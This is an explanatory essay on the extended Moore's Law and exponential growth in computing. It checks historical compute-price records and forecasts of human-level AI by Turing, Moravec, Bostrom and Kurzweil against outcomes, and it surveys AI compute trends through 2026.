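# The Extended Moore's Law and the difficulty of imagining exponential growth in computing

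## Moore's Law, its extension and the arithmetic of doubling

The extended Moore's Law is the claim that the computing power a fixed sum buys, after inflation, grows exponentially over many decades, and that this growth continued as vacuum tubes replaced electromechanical calculators and silicon chips replaced vacuum tubes. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by a constant factor in each equal period, so the amount added keeps rising. The name comes from Moore's Law, a narrower observation about the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore made that observation in 1965, three years before he co-founded the chipmaker Intel.

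Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) combine the extended law with a claim about psychology. They argue that computing power grows exponentially but people imagine it growing by the same amount every year, so people underestimate future computers, and in particular how well future AI systems will do on researchers' tests.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the argument its best-known form in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of history with a "historical exponential" one, and argued that most long-range technical forecasts are far too low because forecasters assume the recent pace will continue. He said that experts do this too, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. One of his examples is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and doubted that anyone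 could finish in fifteen years. The job would have taken 10,000 years at a constant pace, but if output doubled every year, it would have been finished in the fourteenth year.

Kurzweil chose his examples after the fact, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such doubts turn out to be wrong. He also described the opposite mistake, made by investors in the late 1990s who understood that the Internet was growing exponentially and then bid share prices higher than exponential growth could justify.

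The writer Benjamin Todd makes a recent version of this argument in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly over the previous 18 months than it did. Superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Low forecasts are consistent with the argument that people think linearly about exponential growth, but people can also forecast too low for many other reasons.

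Each step could be wrong even if the others are right. Growth in computing might slow. People might judge that growth well enough once they see the figures in a suitable form. A doubling of computing power might raise a test score by only a point or two. Historical forecasts, price records, laboratory experiments and forecasting contests provide evidence on these possibilities separately.

### What Moore forecast

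In 1965 Moore was research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) tracked the number of components on a chip at which each component costs least. Adding components to a simple circuit spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them. Beyond some point, too many of the finished chips are faulty, and the cost per component rises again. Moore put the cheapest point at 50 components in 1965. He thought this number was doubling roughly every year, so he expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

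Retellings often start from 64 components instead of 50 because the vertical axis of Moore's graph counts powers of two. His line runs from 2^6 (64) in 1965 to 2^16 (65,536) in 1975, which is ten doublings. The starting figure is also close to the laboratory figure for 1965. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) reports that roughly 60 components fitted on a chip in the laboratory that year.

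Moore drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. His forecast still did well. He predicted ten doublings over the decade, and the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine. Starting from 64 components, nine doublings make 32,768, half of what Moore forecast. Someone in 1965 who took the latest yearly gain, about 32 components, and added it ten more times would have forecast 384, which is too low by a factor of 85.

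Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth into its sources to see whether it could last. He wrote that the most complex chips held about 65,000 times as many components as the single transistor of 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called circuit and device cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, because the best designs already packed components almost as tightly as the line width allowed.

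Moore saw no reason for the other two causes of growth to slow, so he projected a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. His own figures give a factor of 640 over 16 years, which is 9.3 doublings, or one every 21 months, close to the rate he projected. This forecast is better founded than the one from 1965 because it rests on the causes of the growth as well as its past course. It also shows that an exponential trend can change its rate and remain exponential.

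Many people remember a third figure, 18 months. The investor Steve Jurvetson points out in *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) that Moore never gave it. It came from David House, a colleague at Intel, who predicted that chip performance would double every 18 months because components would become faster as well as more numerous. The two predictions have since merged. Chemeketa Community College's textbook *Moore's Law* first describes Moore's prediction as a doubling of transistors every two years, then uses the same name for a doubling of processing power every 18 months.

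### Components, computation per dollar and total computing power

The confusion over 18 months is one example of how people use "Moore's Law" for several quantities that grow at different rates. In an argument about AI, people can switch from one quantity to another without anyone noticing.

Moore counted components per chip, a number that hardly any computer buyer cares about. As Jurvetson puts it, customers pay for speed and storage, so the more useful measure is computation per constant dollar, or price-performance. This measure also works for machines without chips. Jurvetson's chart, which updates one of Kurzweil's, starts in the era of the 1890 census machines and covers a ten-quintillion-fold improvement (a one with nineteen zeros).

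The term "extended Moore's Law" has no official definition. Nagy and colleagues write in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* that, since Moore's papers, others have stretched the hypothesis to almost every performance measure for computer hardware, with varying doubling times. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021) objects to this stretching, arguing that a law belongs to a particular observation and stops holding when the observation does. The objection is fair, because a trend that its defenders may redefine whenever it falters can never be wrong.

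Engineers also speak of extending Moore's Law, but in a different sense. *Challenges to Keeping the Computer Industry Centered in the US* (Conte, Debenedictis and colleagues, 2017) uses the industry's phrase "More Moore" for efforts to continue the law itself past 2021, when the semiconductor industry's roadmap projected it would end. Even if those efforts failed, computation per dollar could keep rising by other means.

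The argument about AI uses the economic sense of Moore's Law, in which computation per constant dollar grows exponentially across successive technologies, before and after the silicon chip. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), similarly generalises Moore's Law to an exponentially falling cost per unit of computation. The claim that this growth continues across technologies is bold, because any single technology tends to follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. According to Jurvetson, the long trend survives because a new technology takes over as the old one flattens. Moore's reasoning about faulty chips and line widths does not guarantee that such a replacement will appear.

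Even within the chip era, computing power can grow at a different rate from transistor counts. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil argued that computing power doubles every year although transistor counts double only every two. He reasoned that in two years chips gain twice as many transistors, each running twice as fast, which quadruples their computing power. That was reasonable while chips kept getting faster, but clock speeds levelled off in the early 2000s, when faster chips began to produce more heat than designers could remove. Since then, rising clock speeds have no longer been able to turn a two-year doubling of transistors into a one-year doubling of computing power.

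The total computing power used for AI depends on spending as well as on computation per dollar. If a company's budget grows tenfold while each dollar buys eight times as much computation, its computing power grows eightyfold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 300,000-fold rise between 2012 and 2018 in the training compute of the largest AI systems, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. This is a doubling about every four months. Moore's two-year doublings would have produced only an eightfold rise over those six years, so most of the increase must have come from developers using more chips for longer. Such growth can continue only as long as budgets grow too, which makes it a poor guide to the extended law.

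### The arithmetic

A quantity that starts at N₀ and doubles every T years has reached, after t years,

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

The exponent t/T is the number of doublings in time t, where T is the doubling time. Small differences in T greatly change the total growth over long periods, as the growth factors below show.

| Doubling time | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
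| Two years | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 33.6 million |
| 18 months | 102 | 10,321 | 1.05 million | 10.8 billion |
| One year | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 1.07 billion | 1.13 quadrillion |

One can also calculate a doubling time from growth reported in another form. For example, AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* cites Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimate that the number of instructions per second a dollar buys rose tenfold every 5.6 years. A tenfold increase is about 3.32 doublings, so the doubling time is 5.6 / 3.32 years, or about 20 months.

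Someone who has watched computing power per dollar double every two years for a decade has seen it rise 32-fold, from a level of 1 to 32. If they assume that growth is additive, they will add 31 for each further decade and forecast a level of 63 twenty years from the start and 94 after thirty. If the doubling continues, the levels will be 1,024 and 32,768, so the thirty-year forecast is too low by a factor of almost 350.

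The forecast also fails if the person uses the latest pace instead of the first decade's average, which is lower. Between years eight and ten the level rose from 16 to 32, a gain of eight a year. Twenty more years at that pace bring it to 192, which is double the earlier forecast but still too low by a factor of 170. Given enough time, a straight line drawn from any recent stretch of the curve will fail in much the same way.

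Each doubling adds more than all the earlier growth put together, which is easy to state but hard to grasp intuitively. Doubling every two years for thirty years gives fifteen doublings. The first fourteen take the level from 1 to 16,384, a gain of 16,383, and the fifteenth adds 16,384 in two years. Kurzweil illustrates this with a parable about lily pads that double every few days on a lake. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 percent of the water and goes on holiday. Within weeks, after seven more doublings, they cover the whole lake.

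People who think in doublings can still forecast too high or too low if they use the wrong doubling time. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 32,768 over thirty years. Someone who assumes a doubling time of 18 months will forecast a factor of 1.05 million, which is 32 times too high, and someone who assumes one year will be too high by a factor of 32,768. A wrong forecast of computing power therefore does not by itself show that the forecaster failed to imagine exponential growth.

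### Logarithmic scales

Charts of computing power nearly always use a logarithmic scale, an axis on which equal distances stand for equal factors. The distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula above gives

log N(t) = log N₀ + (t/T) × log 2

This is the equation of a straight line whose steepness depends only on the doubling time. A reader can extend the trend with a ruler and see whether it has sped up (the line bends upward) or slowed down (it flattens). Moore made his 1965 forecast by extending such a line.

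On an ordinary chart 20 centimetres tall, the first twenty years of the thirty-year example lie in the bottom six millimetres, so the curve looks flat and then seems to shoot upward. Kurzweil called the place where it turns the "knee of the curve", and thought in 2005 that information technology was just reaching it. Jurvetson, who shares most of Kurzweil's outlook, rightly disagrees with him here. On an ordinary chart that ends in 2010, computing seems to take off around 2000, but if the chart is extended to 2020, everything before 2010 looks flat. The growth factor is the same throughout, so the position of the bend depends on where the chart ends.

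Logarithmic charts make huge differences look modest. Jurvetson's has one tick on the vertical axis for every factor of 100, so the gap between 94 and 32,768 is little more than one tick. A reader could extend the line correctly and still have no sense of how much computing power it represents.

### Benchmarks and saturation

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On most benchmarks, the score is the percentage of tasks a system gets right. Such a score cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. A score of 10 percent can double only three times, to 20, 40 and then 80 percent. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, even if the computing power behind them grows by a steady factor every year.

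Benchmarks therefore eventually stop separating strong systems, because scores get too near the ceiling. Researchers call such benchmarks saturated, and saturation has been happening faster. According to Hernandez and Brown, AI systems took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and seven years on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. GLUE, a set of language tasks released in 2018, took nine months.

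Near 100 percent accuracy, equal gains in percentage points represent very different amounts of progress. Hernandez and Brown compare two five-point gains, from 89 to 94 percent and from 94.99 to 99.99 percent. The first cuts the error rate nearly in half, from 11 to 6 percent, while the second cuts it by a factor of about 500, from 5.01 to 0.01 percent.

Better methods can also raise scores without any extra computing power. Hernandez and Brown measured how many operations it took to train a system to the level of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. By 2019 the number had fallen by a factor of 44. They estimated that Moore's Law lowered the price of computation by a factor of 11 over the same seven years, so even an exact forecast of that price would have missed the larger effect.

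Thinking in straight lines does not always lead people to expect too little of AI. When progress follows an S-curve, a linear forecast is too low near the bottom, as Kurzweil would expect, but too high near the top. For example, if a system scores 50 percent on a test this year and its successor scores 80 percent next year, a straight line predicts an impossible 110 percent for the year after.

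## Machine-intelligence forecasts drawn from a century of cheaper computing

From the 1970s onwards, a handful of forecasters extrapolated the exponential fall in the price of computation instead of assuming linear progress. They estimated how much computation a human brain performs and worked out when machines would match it. The accuracy of their forecasts depends partly on the price record they extended, which is less regular than it appears in popular charts.

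### The price record since 1850

The most careful long-run record is the economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compares 253 devices, from early adding machines to the personal computers of 2006, with a person calculating by hand.

Nobody has run the same task on all these machines, so he joined several measures end to end. For machines up to about 1944, he used the time they took to add, since almost no commercial machine did anything else. For later computers he used formulas that also count memory and word length, and for recent ones he used how fast they run suites of test programs. Hand calculation counts as one unit, roughly the power of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80.

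Joining measures in this way could introduce an error that grows over the decades. As a check, a colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a desktop computer. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this test and 410 billion times by Nordhaus's index.

By 2006, computing power cost about seven trillion times less, after inflation, than hand calculation had in 1850. That is 43 halvings, nearly all of them after the Second World War. Nordhaus found that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s improved on a skilled clerk by perhaps a factor of ten. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion from the Japanese postal ministry still beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four rounds out of five.

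Nordhaus dates the break in the trend to 1944, although neighbouring years fit the data almost as well. His growth rates imply that the price of computing halved about every 22 months between 1945 and 1980 and every 13 months after that. A halving took more than three years from 1975 to 1985, but 11 months from 1985 to 1995.

This strongly supports the extended Moore's Law from the mid-1940s onwards, through vacuum tubes, transistors and chips, but is evidence against it for earlier decades. In Nordhaus's regression, the price of computing before 1945 fell by 0.6 percent a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

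### Kurzweil's 49 machines

The popular version of the record starts earlier and looks smoother. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed that $1,000 bought for 49 famous calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century. Even on a logarithmic scale, the points curved upward. By his reading, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted this formula to the points, where C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

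log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The growth rate in this formula itself grows exponentially, a pattern Kurzweil calls double exponential. The formula gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950, 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023.

Kurzweil's formula gives a 1.5-trillion-fold improvement in computation per dollar from 1940 to 2006. Nordhaus's figures give the same factor, starting from his typical machine of 1900 to 1939. The two differ widely for the earlier period. Kurzweil's formula gives a rise of about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, while Nordhaus's typical machine of those decades was only five times cheaper to use than a clerk with a pencil.

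Nordhaus warns that estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three, but this is far too little to explain a more than thousandfold gap. The choice of machines probably matters more. Kurzweil picked famous ones, and the source list for his chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, includes several online chronologies of computing history. A machine usually enters such a chronology because it was ahead of its time. Some early machines are also hard to place on a common scale. The tabulator used in the 1890 census could count people in categories, but it could not subtract, multiply or divide.

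Kurzweil's reading of the data has also changed. In a 1995 talk, later published as *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001), he described the chart as an essentially straight line and said that speed had doubled every 18 months since 1890. That rate would mean 70 doublings by 1995, a factor of 10^21. His later formula gives about 10^14 for the same period.

Jurvetson's version of the chart extends the curve into the 2020s. The best machines on it are first Intel's general-purpose processors, then Nvidia's graphics chips, and finally chips designed for neural networks. Some of the newest chips reach their highest speeds with 8-bit numbers, which are precise enough for neural networks but not for most scientific work. A calculation at the right-hand end of the chart therefore involves less work than one in the middle.

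### Why one technology should follow another

Kurzweil does not treat the curve as a coincidence. He argues that engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so progress feeds on itself. In the appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he writes V for the computing power a fixed sum buys and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and assumes that

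V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises over time, which produces his double exponential.

Kurzweil relies on the same succession of S-curves as Jurvetson to get past the limits of any single technology. He counts five technologies so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next.

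The equations support this less than they seem to. Nobody has measured W, and the model can only produce growth because it has no term for physical limits or for problems that get harder as the easy ones are solved. The historical argument rests on four transitions between technologies, all identified afterwards.

When a technology's progress flattens, demand for new ideas grows. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) recalls that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that chips were near their limits. The finest details were about three micrometres across, barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. According to Moravec, research laboratories had had solutions for years, and manufacturers paid to develop them once they had to. This is a reason to distrust announcements that a technology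 is finished. It is weak evidence that new technologies take over from stalled ones, because in this case the same technology survived.

Nordhaus also observes that all the improvement in the three decades before 2006 came from refining one combination, the stored-program design of 1946 and the microprocessor of 1971. By his figures, those decades account for more than half of the orders of magnitude gained since 1940. Most of the gain therefore came from a single long-lived technology, though a chart divided into five eras can give the impression that it came from replacing one technology with another.

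Kurzweil's theory also predicts that doubling times keep getting shorter, which later data can test. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. The table converts their rates of price decline, which they give in base-10 logarithms, into doubling times for computation per dollar.

| Period | General-purpose processors | Graphics processors | Kurzweil's formula, mid-period |
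|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | no data | 1.2 years |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) | 1.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 3.7 years | 1.0 years |

The figure of 21 years exaggerates the slowdown because it averages four tests, including one on which computation became more expensive. The other three alone give about eight years. The estimate for graphics processors is also uncertain, ranging from roughly 2.7 to 6 years, but even the fast end is much slower than Kurzweil's theory requires.

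So he was half right. Another kind of chip did take over when the performance of general-purpose processors levelled off, and Coyle and Hampton conclude that the long-run fall in the cost of computation has continued. But the new chip was still flat silicon, not one of the exotic replacements he had listed, and growth was slower after the switch.

### How much computation is a brain worth?

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* made its forecast in 1950, before there was a trend in computing to extrapolate. It proposed the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that in about fifty years a computer with a memory of 10^9 bits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it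 correctly after five minutes. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 bits, and he favoured the lower figures. He expected engineers to supply the memory and thought the main difficulty would be writing the program.

Others in the field paid even less attention to hardware. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford in the 1970s, held that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

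Moravec disagreed because of his work on computer vision. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his department's mainframe could not process stereo images in anything like real time, which suggested that imitating a whole nervous system was far out of reach. He compared the number of switching operations in a brain with those in a computer and arrived at about 10^12 (a trillion) operations a second. The computers available to AI researchers managed a million. His estimate led him to expect human-level AI later than his colleagues did, and they found it horribly pessimistic.

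In 1974 he proposed connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, which he thought would take about ten years and a few billion dollars. No government offered the money. By the end of the decade he was hoping for a supercomputer in about 20 years, and in the mid-1980s he gave up on special projects and calculated when an ordinary computer would be cheap enough. The two early dates were wrong because he misjudged budgets. The price of computation fell as he expected, but AI researchers mostly used cheaper machines rather than faster ones. In the 1980s they were still working at about a million instructions a second, on workstations costing tens of thousands of dollars instead of million-dollar mainframes.

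Moravec based his later estimates of the brain's computing power on the retina, the part of the nervous system whose job is easiest to compare with a computer program. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 (100 trillion) instructions a second.

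The estimate is fairly solid up to the last step, which assumes that a piece of brain does as much computation as a piece of retina of the same size. In the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons instead, and his estimate was a tenth as large.

Moravec found some support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about a thirtieth of that power, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the comparison would also have fit a brain estimate several times higher or lower.

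In 1998 Hans Moravec wrote that computer performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months, and that at this rate machines suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. He assumed a price of about $1,000 for the robot's "brain", reasoning that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do what millions of people already could.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom based his forecast on supercomputers instead. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, also from 1998, he estimated the requirement at 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second. Assuming that computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, he expected the fastest machines to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

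Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, and 10^19 for one that also reproduces the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection. On his curve, a supercomputer would match one brain by 2010, and $1,000 would buy the same computing power around 2023.

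### How the hardware forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Requirement | Assumed doubling time | Forecast date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10^9 bits of memory | none | about 2000 | common in personal computers by about 2000 |
| Bostrom, 1998, supercomputer | 10^14 operations a second | 12–18 months | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998, supercomputer | 10^17 | 12–18 months | 2015–2024 | 2018 |
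| Moravec, 1998, $1,000 machine | 10^14 | 12 months | 2020s | about 2022, for graphics chips |
| Kurzweil, 2001, supercomputer | 2 × 10^16 | 12 months, shortening | 2010 | 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 2001, $1,000 machine | 2 × 10^16 | 12 months, shortening | about 2023 | missed by a factor of over 200 |

The two $1,000 forecasts need interpreting because $1,000 of computing power can mean different things. Grace (2015) checked Moravec's line partway and found that computing cost about $3 per billion operations a second, compared with the about $1 that the line implied. That is a respectable result for a 17-year extrapolation.

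Graphics cards do better. Nvidia's RTX 4090, released in late 2022, cost about $1,600, or roughly $1,000 in 2001 dollars, and had a peak speed of about 8 × 10^13 operations a second. Grace's rough conversion between instructions and arithmetic operations puts Moravec's target at about 4 × 10^13 operations a second, so the card passed it. This test is generous because it uses peak speed and ignores the cost of the rest of the computer.

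The same card reached less than a hundredth of even Kurzweil's lower figure of 10^16. However, his projections after 2000 assumed the simple calculations a neural network needs, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. With 8-bit arithmetic, the card is about eight times faster but still falls short by a factor of 15. Kurzweil was wrong to assume that growth would keep speeding up. In ordinary arithmetic, the card of late 2022 reached the level his formula had predicted for 2016.

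### Why the brain estimate matters so little

A reader may wonder how such forecasts could come close at all, given that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 100,000. Exponential growth makes the date insensitive to the estimate. If the true requirement is k times the assumed one and the doubling time is T, the forecast is late by

delay = T × log₂ k

If an estimate of the computing power needed is ten times too low, the forecast date slips by about five years, because a tenfold increase takes 3.32 doublings (log₂ 10) at 18 months each. Moravec raised his estimate from 10^12 to 10^14 between 1974 and the late 1990s, which moves the date by only ten years at that rate. Kurzweil's detailed brain simulation requires a thousand times as much computing power as his simple one, but on his accelerating curve this moves the date only from 2023 to about 2031.

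The advantage shrinks when growth slows. At the 3.7-year doubling time of graphics processors since 2015, the same tenfold error shifts the forecast by 12 years, and a thousandfold error shifts it by 37. An error in the doubling time is more serious in a long forecast because it accumulates with each doubling.

### The Turing test and the Kapor wager

The forecasters also gave dates for machine intelligence, which is not the same as reaching a certain number of operations a second. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil's book predicts a machine able to pass a Turing test by 2029 and a technological singularity, meaning a disruptive transformation of human society by machine intelligence, around 2045. AI Impacts judges that the 2045 date comes largely from extending hardware trends and guessing how much machine computation such a disruption would take.

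In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. They staked $20,000 for charity and agreed on terms much stricter than Turing's. Three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it at least as human as two of the three people. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and a life, which a machine could not pick up by reading.

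Machines have since passed the easier version of Turing's test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators took it for the human in 73 percent of games. They were therefore right 27 percent of the time, far below Turing's limit of 70 percent. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, passed for human in 56 percent of games, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, did so in 23 percent.

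Turing's forecast was about 25 years too early, although computers did have the memory he specified by 2000. He also specified too little memory. The version of Llama in the experiment has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, some 6,500 times his figure of 10^9. A smaller program may be able to do the same, but researchers had not found one by 2000.

The five-minute result does not settle the wager, which requires two-hour interviews, but it makes Kurzweil's date look much better than it did to most people in 2002. His reasoning has held up less well. He expected cheap hardware to come first, and it fell far short of his forecast for 2023, yet a machine passed a version of the test four years before his deadline. His date may have been close because a second error offset the first. Either language models need much less computation than he thought a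 brain performs, or he was wrong to focus on what a $1,000 machine could do, since companies train and run these models on large numbers of expensive chips.

### Hardware without the program

The usual objection to all these forecasts is that they predict faster computing, which may not produce intelligence. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, borrows the writer Vernor Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but is still unlikely to play chess. In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis write that we associate intelligence with quick thinking, yet supercomputers run a billion times faster than people without being intelligent.

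This objection is correct as an argument against reading a date for AI straight off a price chart. By Moravec's estimate, the fastest supercomputers had enough power for a human mind in 2005, but no one knew what program to run on them. Hardware still matters, however. Denning and Lewis say that modern AI would not exist without the advances in computing. Walsh grants that faster computers let researchers learn from larger data sets, and in the same paper he predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. He mainly disputes the idea that machine intelligence will run away exponentially once it starts to improve itself.

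Kurzweil had already conceded that hardware was necessary but not sufficient for machine intelligence, and he told Edge that the software was the more controversial part of his forecast. His main plan for obtaining it was to copy the brain, first with better scanners and then, by about 2030, with billions of robots the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries. The programs that passed the Turing test in 2025 were developed without such scans.

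Moravec gave a better answer, arguing that cheap computation changes how people write software. At a million instructions a second, the best vision programs were tuned by hand by experts and could just about follow a white line. At around 100 million, programs could follow roads, and they had so many adjustable settings that learning from examples worked better than a programmer's judgement. Programs that read printed text changed in the same way. The good ones of the late 1980s relied on hand-made detectors for the parts of letters, while the best of the late 1990s learned everything from data. Moravec expected developers to train future programs on computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the ones that would run them, then copy the result into every machine they sold. Companies now develop language models in much this way.

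## AI computing power since 2010 and what thirty more years would require

The training compute of the most notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Over fifteen years, that is about a 1.5 billion-fold increase, whereas doubling every two years would give a 181-fold increase. Estimates of how long computing can keep growing depend on which of several rates one extends.

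### Current rates

Transistor density, the number of transistors on a given area of chip, now grows more slowly than Moore projected. Chipmakers kept up his two-year doubling until 2017, according to *Silicon-based Josephson junction field-effect transistors enabling cryogenic logic and quantum technologies* (2025), although the last generations took longer to develop because they needed more printing steps. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, puts the current doubling time at more than three years. Zhang uses density rather than transistor count because a manufacturer can raise the count by making the chip larger or putting two chips in one package.

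Computation per dollar has recently grown faster. The research organisation Epoch AI divided the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted price buyers paid for them. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 49 percent more computing power each year, which means the amount doubled every 1.7 years. The measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation so that, unlike on Jurvetson's chart, switching to shorter numbers does not by itself improve a chip's result.

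This record covers only three years, and most of the gain came in one jump. Price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But over a longer period, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years. An older analysis by Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics processors (GPUs) that machine-learning researchers typically used and every 2.95 years for the fastest ones.

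Koomey's law is the best-known record of energy efficiency in computing. In 2010 Jonathan Koomey reported that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century. In 2016 he and Samuel Naffziger found that it had doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000. At that slower rate, efficiency grows about 14-fold in a decade instead of about 80-fold.

AI chips seem to have escaped this slowdown, but partly by switching to shorter numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied chips released from 2007 to 2025 and found that performance per watt in the fastest ones doubled every 1.57 years, the same as Koomey's original rate. That result is for 16-bit numbers. The chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the study uses 32-bit speeds for the earlier years and counts the switch to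 16-bit numbers as progress. For 64-bit numbers, which much scientific work needs, the study's growth rates for speed and power imply a doubling about every 2.6 years.

Training compute has grown fastest. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

The world's total supply of AI computing power grows more slowly than that. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that new global capacity, measured by the chips sold each quarter rather than all those in use, was doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. In 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, it was growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

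By mid-2026, all the AI chips sold to date had 2.6 times as much combined computing power, counted in 8-bit operations, as those sold by a year earlier. Their combined capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, rose 4.6-fold. The figures differ because an agent has to keep a long record of its work in memory, so its performance depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as on chip speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the study behind these figures, explains the index used for the larger one. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process.

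By that index, one Nvidia GB300 is equivalent to eight of the older H200 chips. In a check with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the calculated throughput. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow, because Nvidia's next platform should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

### Cheaper to buy in 2025, dearer to rent in 2026

The chips that companies bought in 2025 gave 91 percent more performance per dollar than those they bought in 2024. Epoch AI's series of purchase prices ends in 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete.

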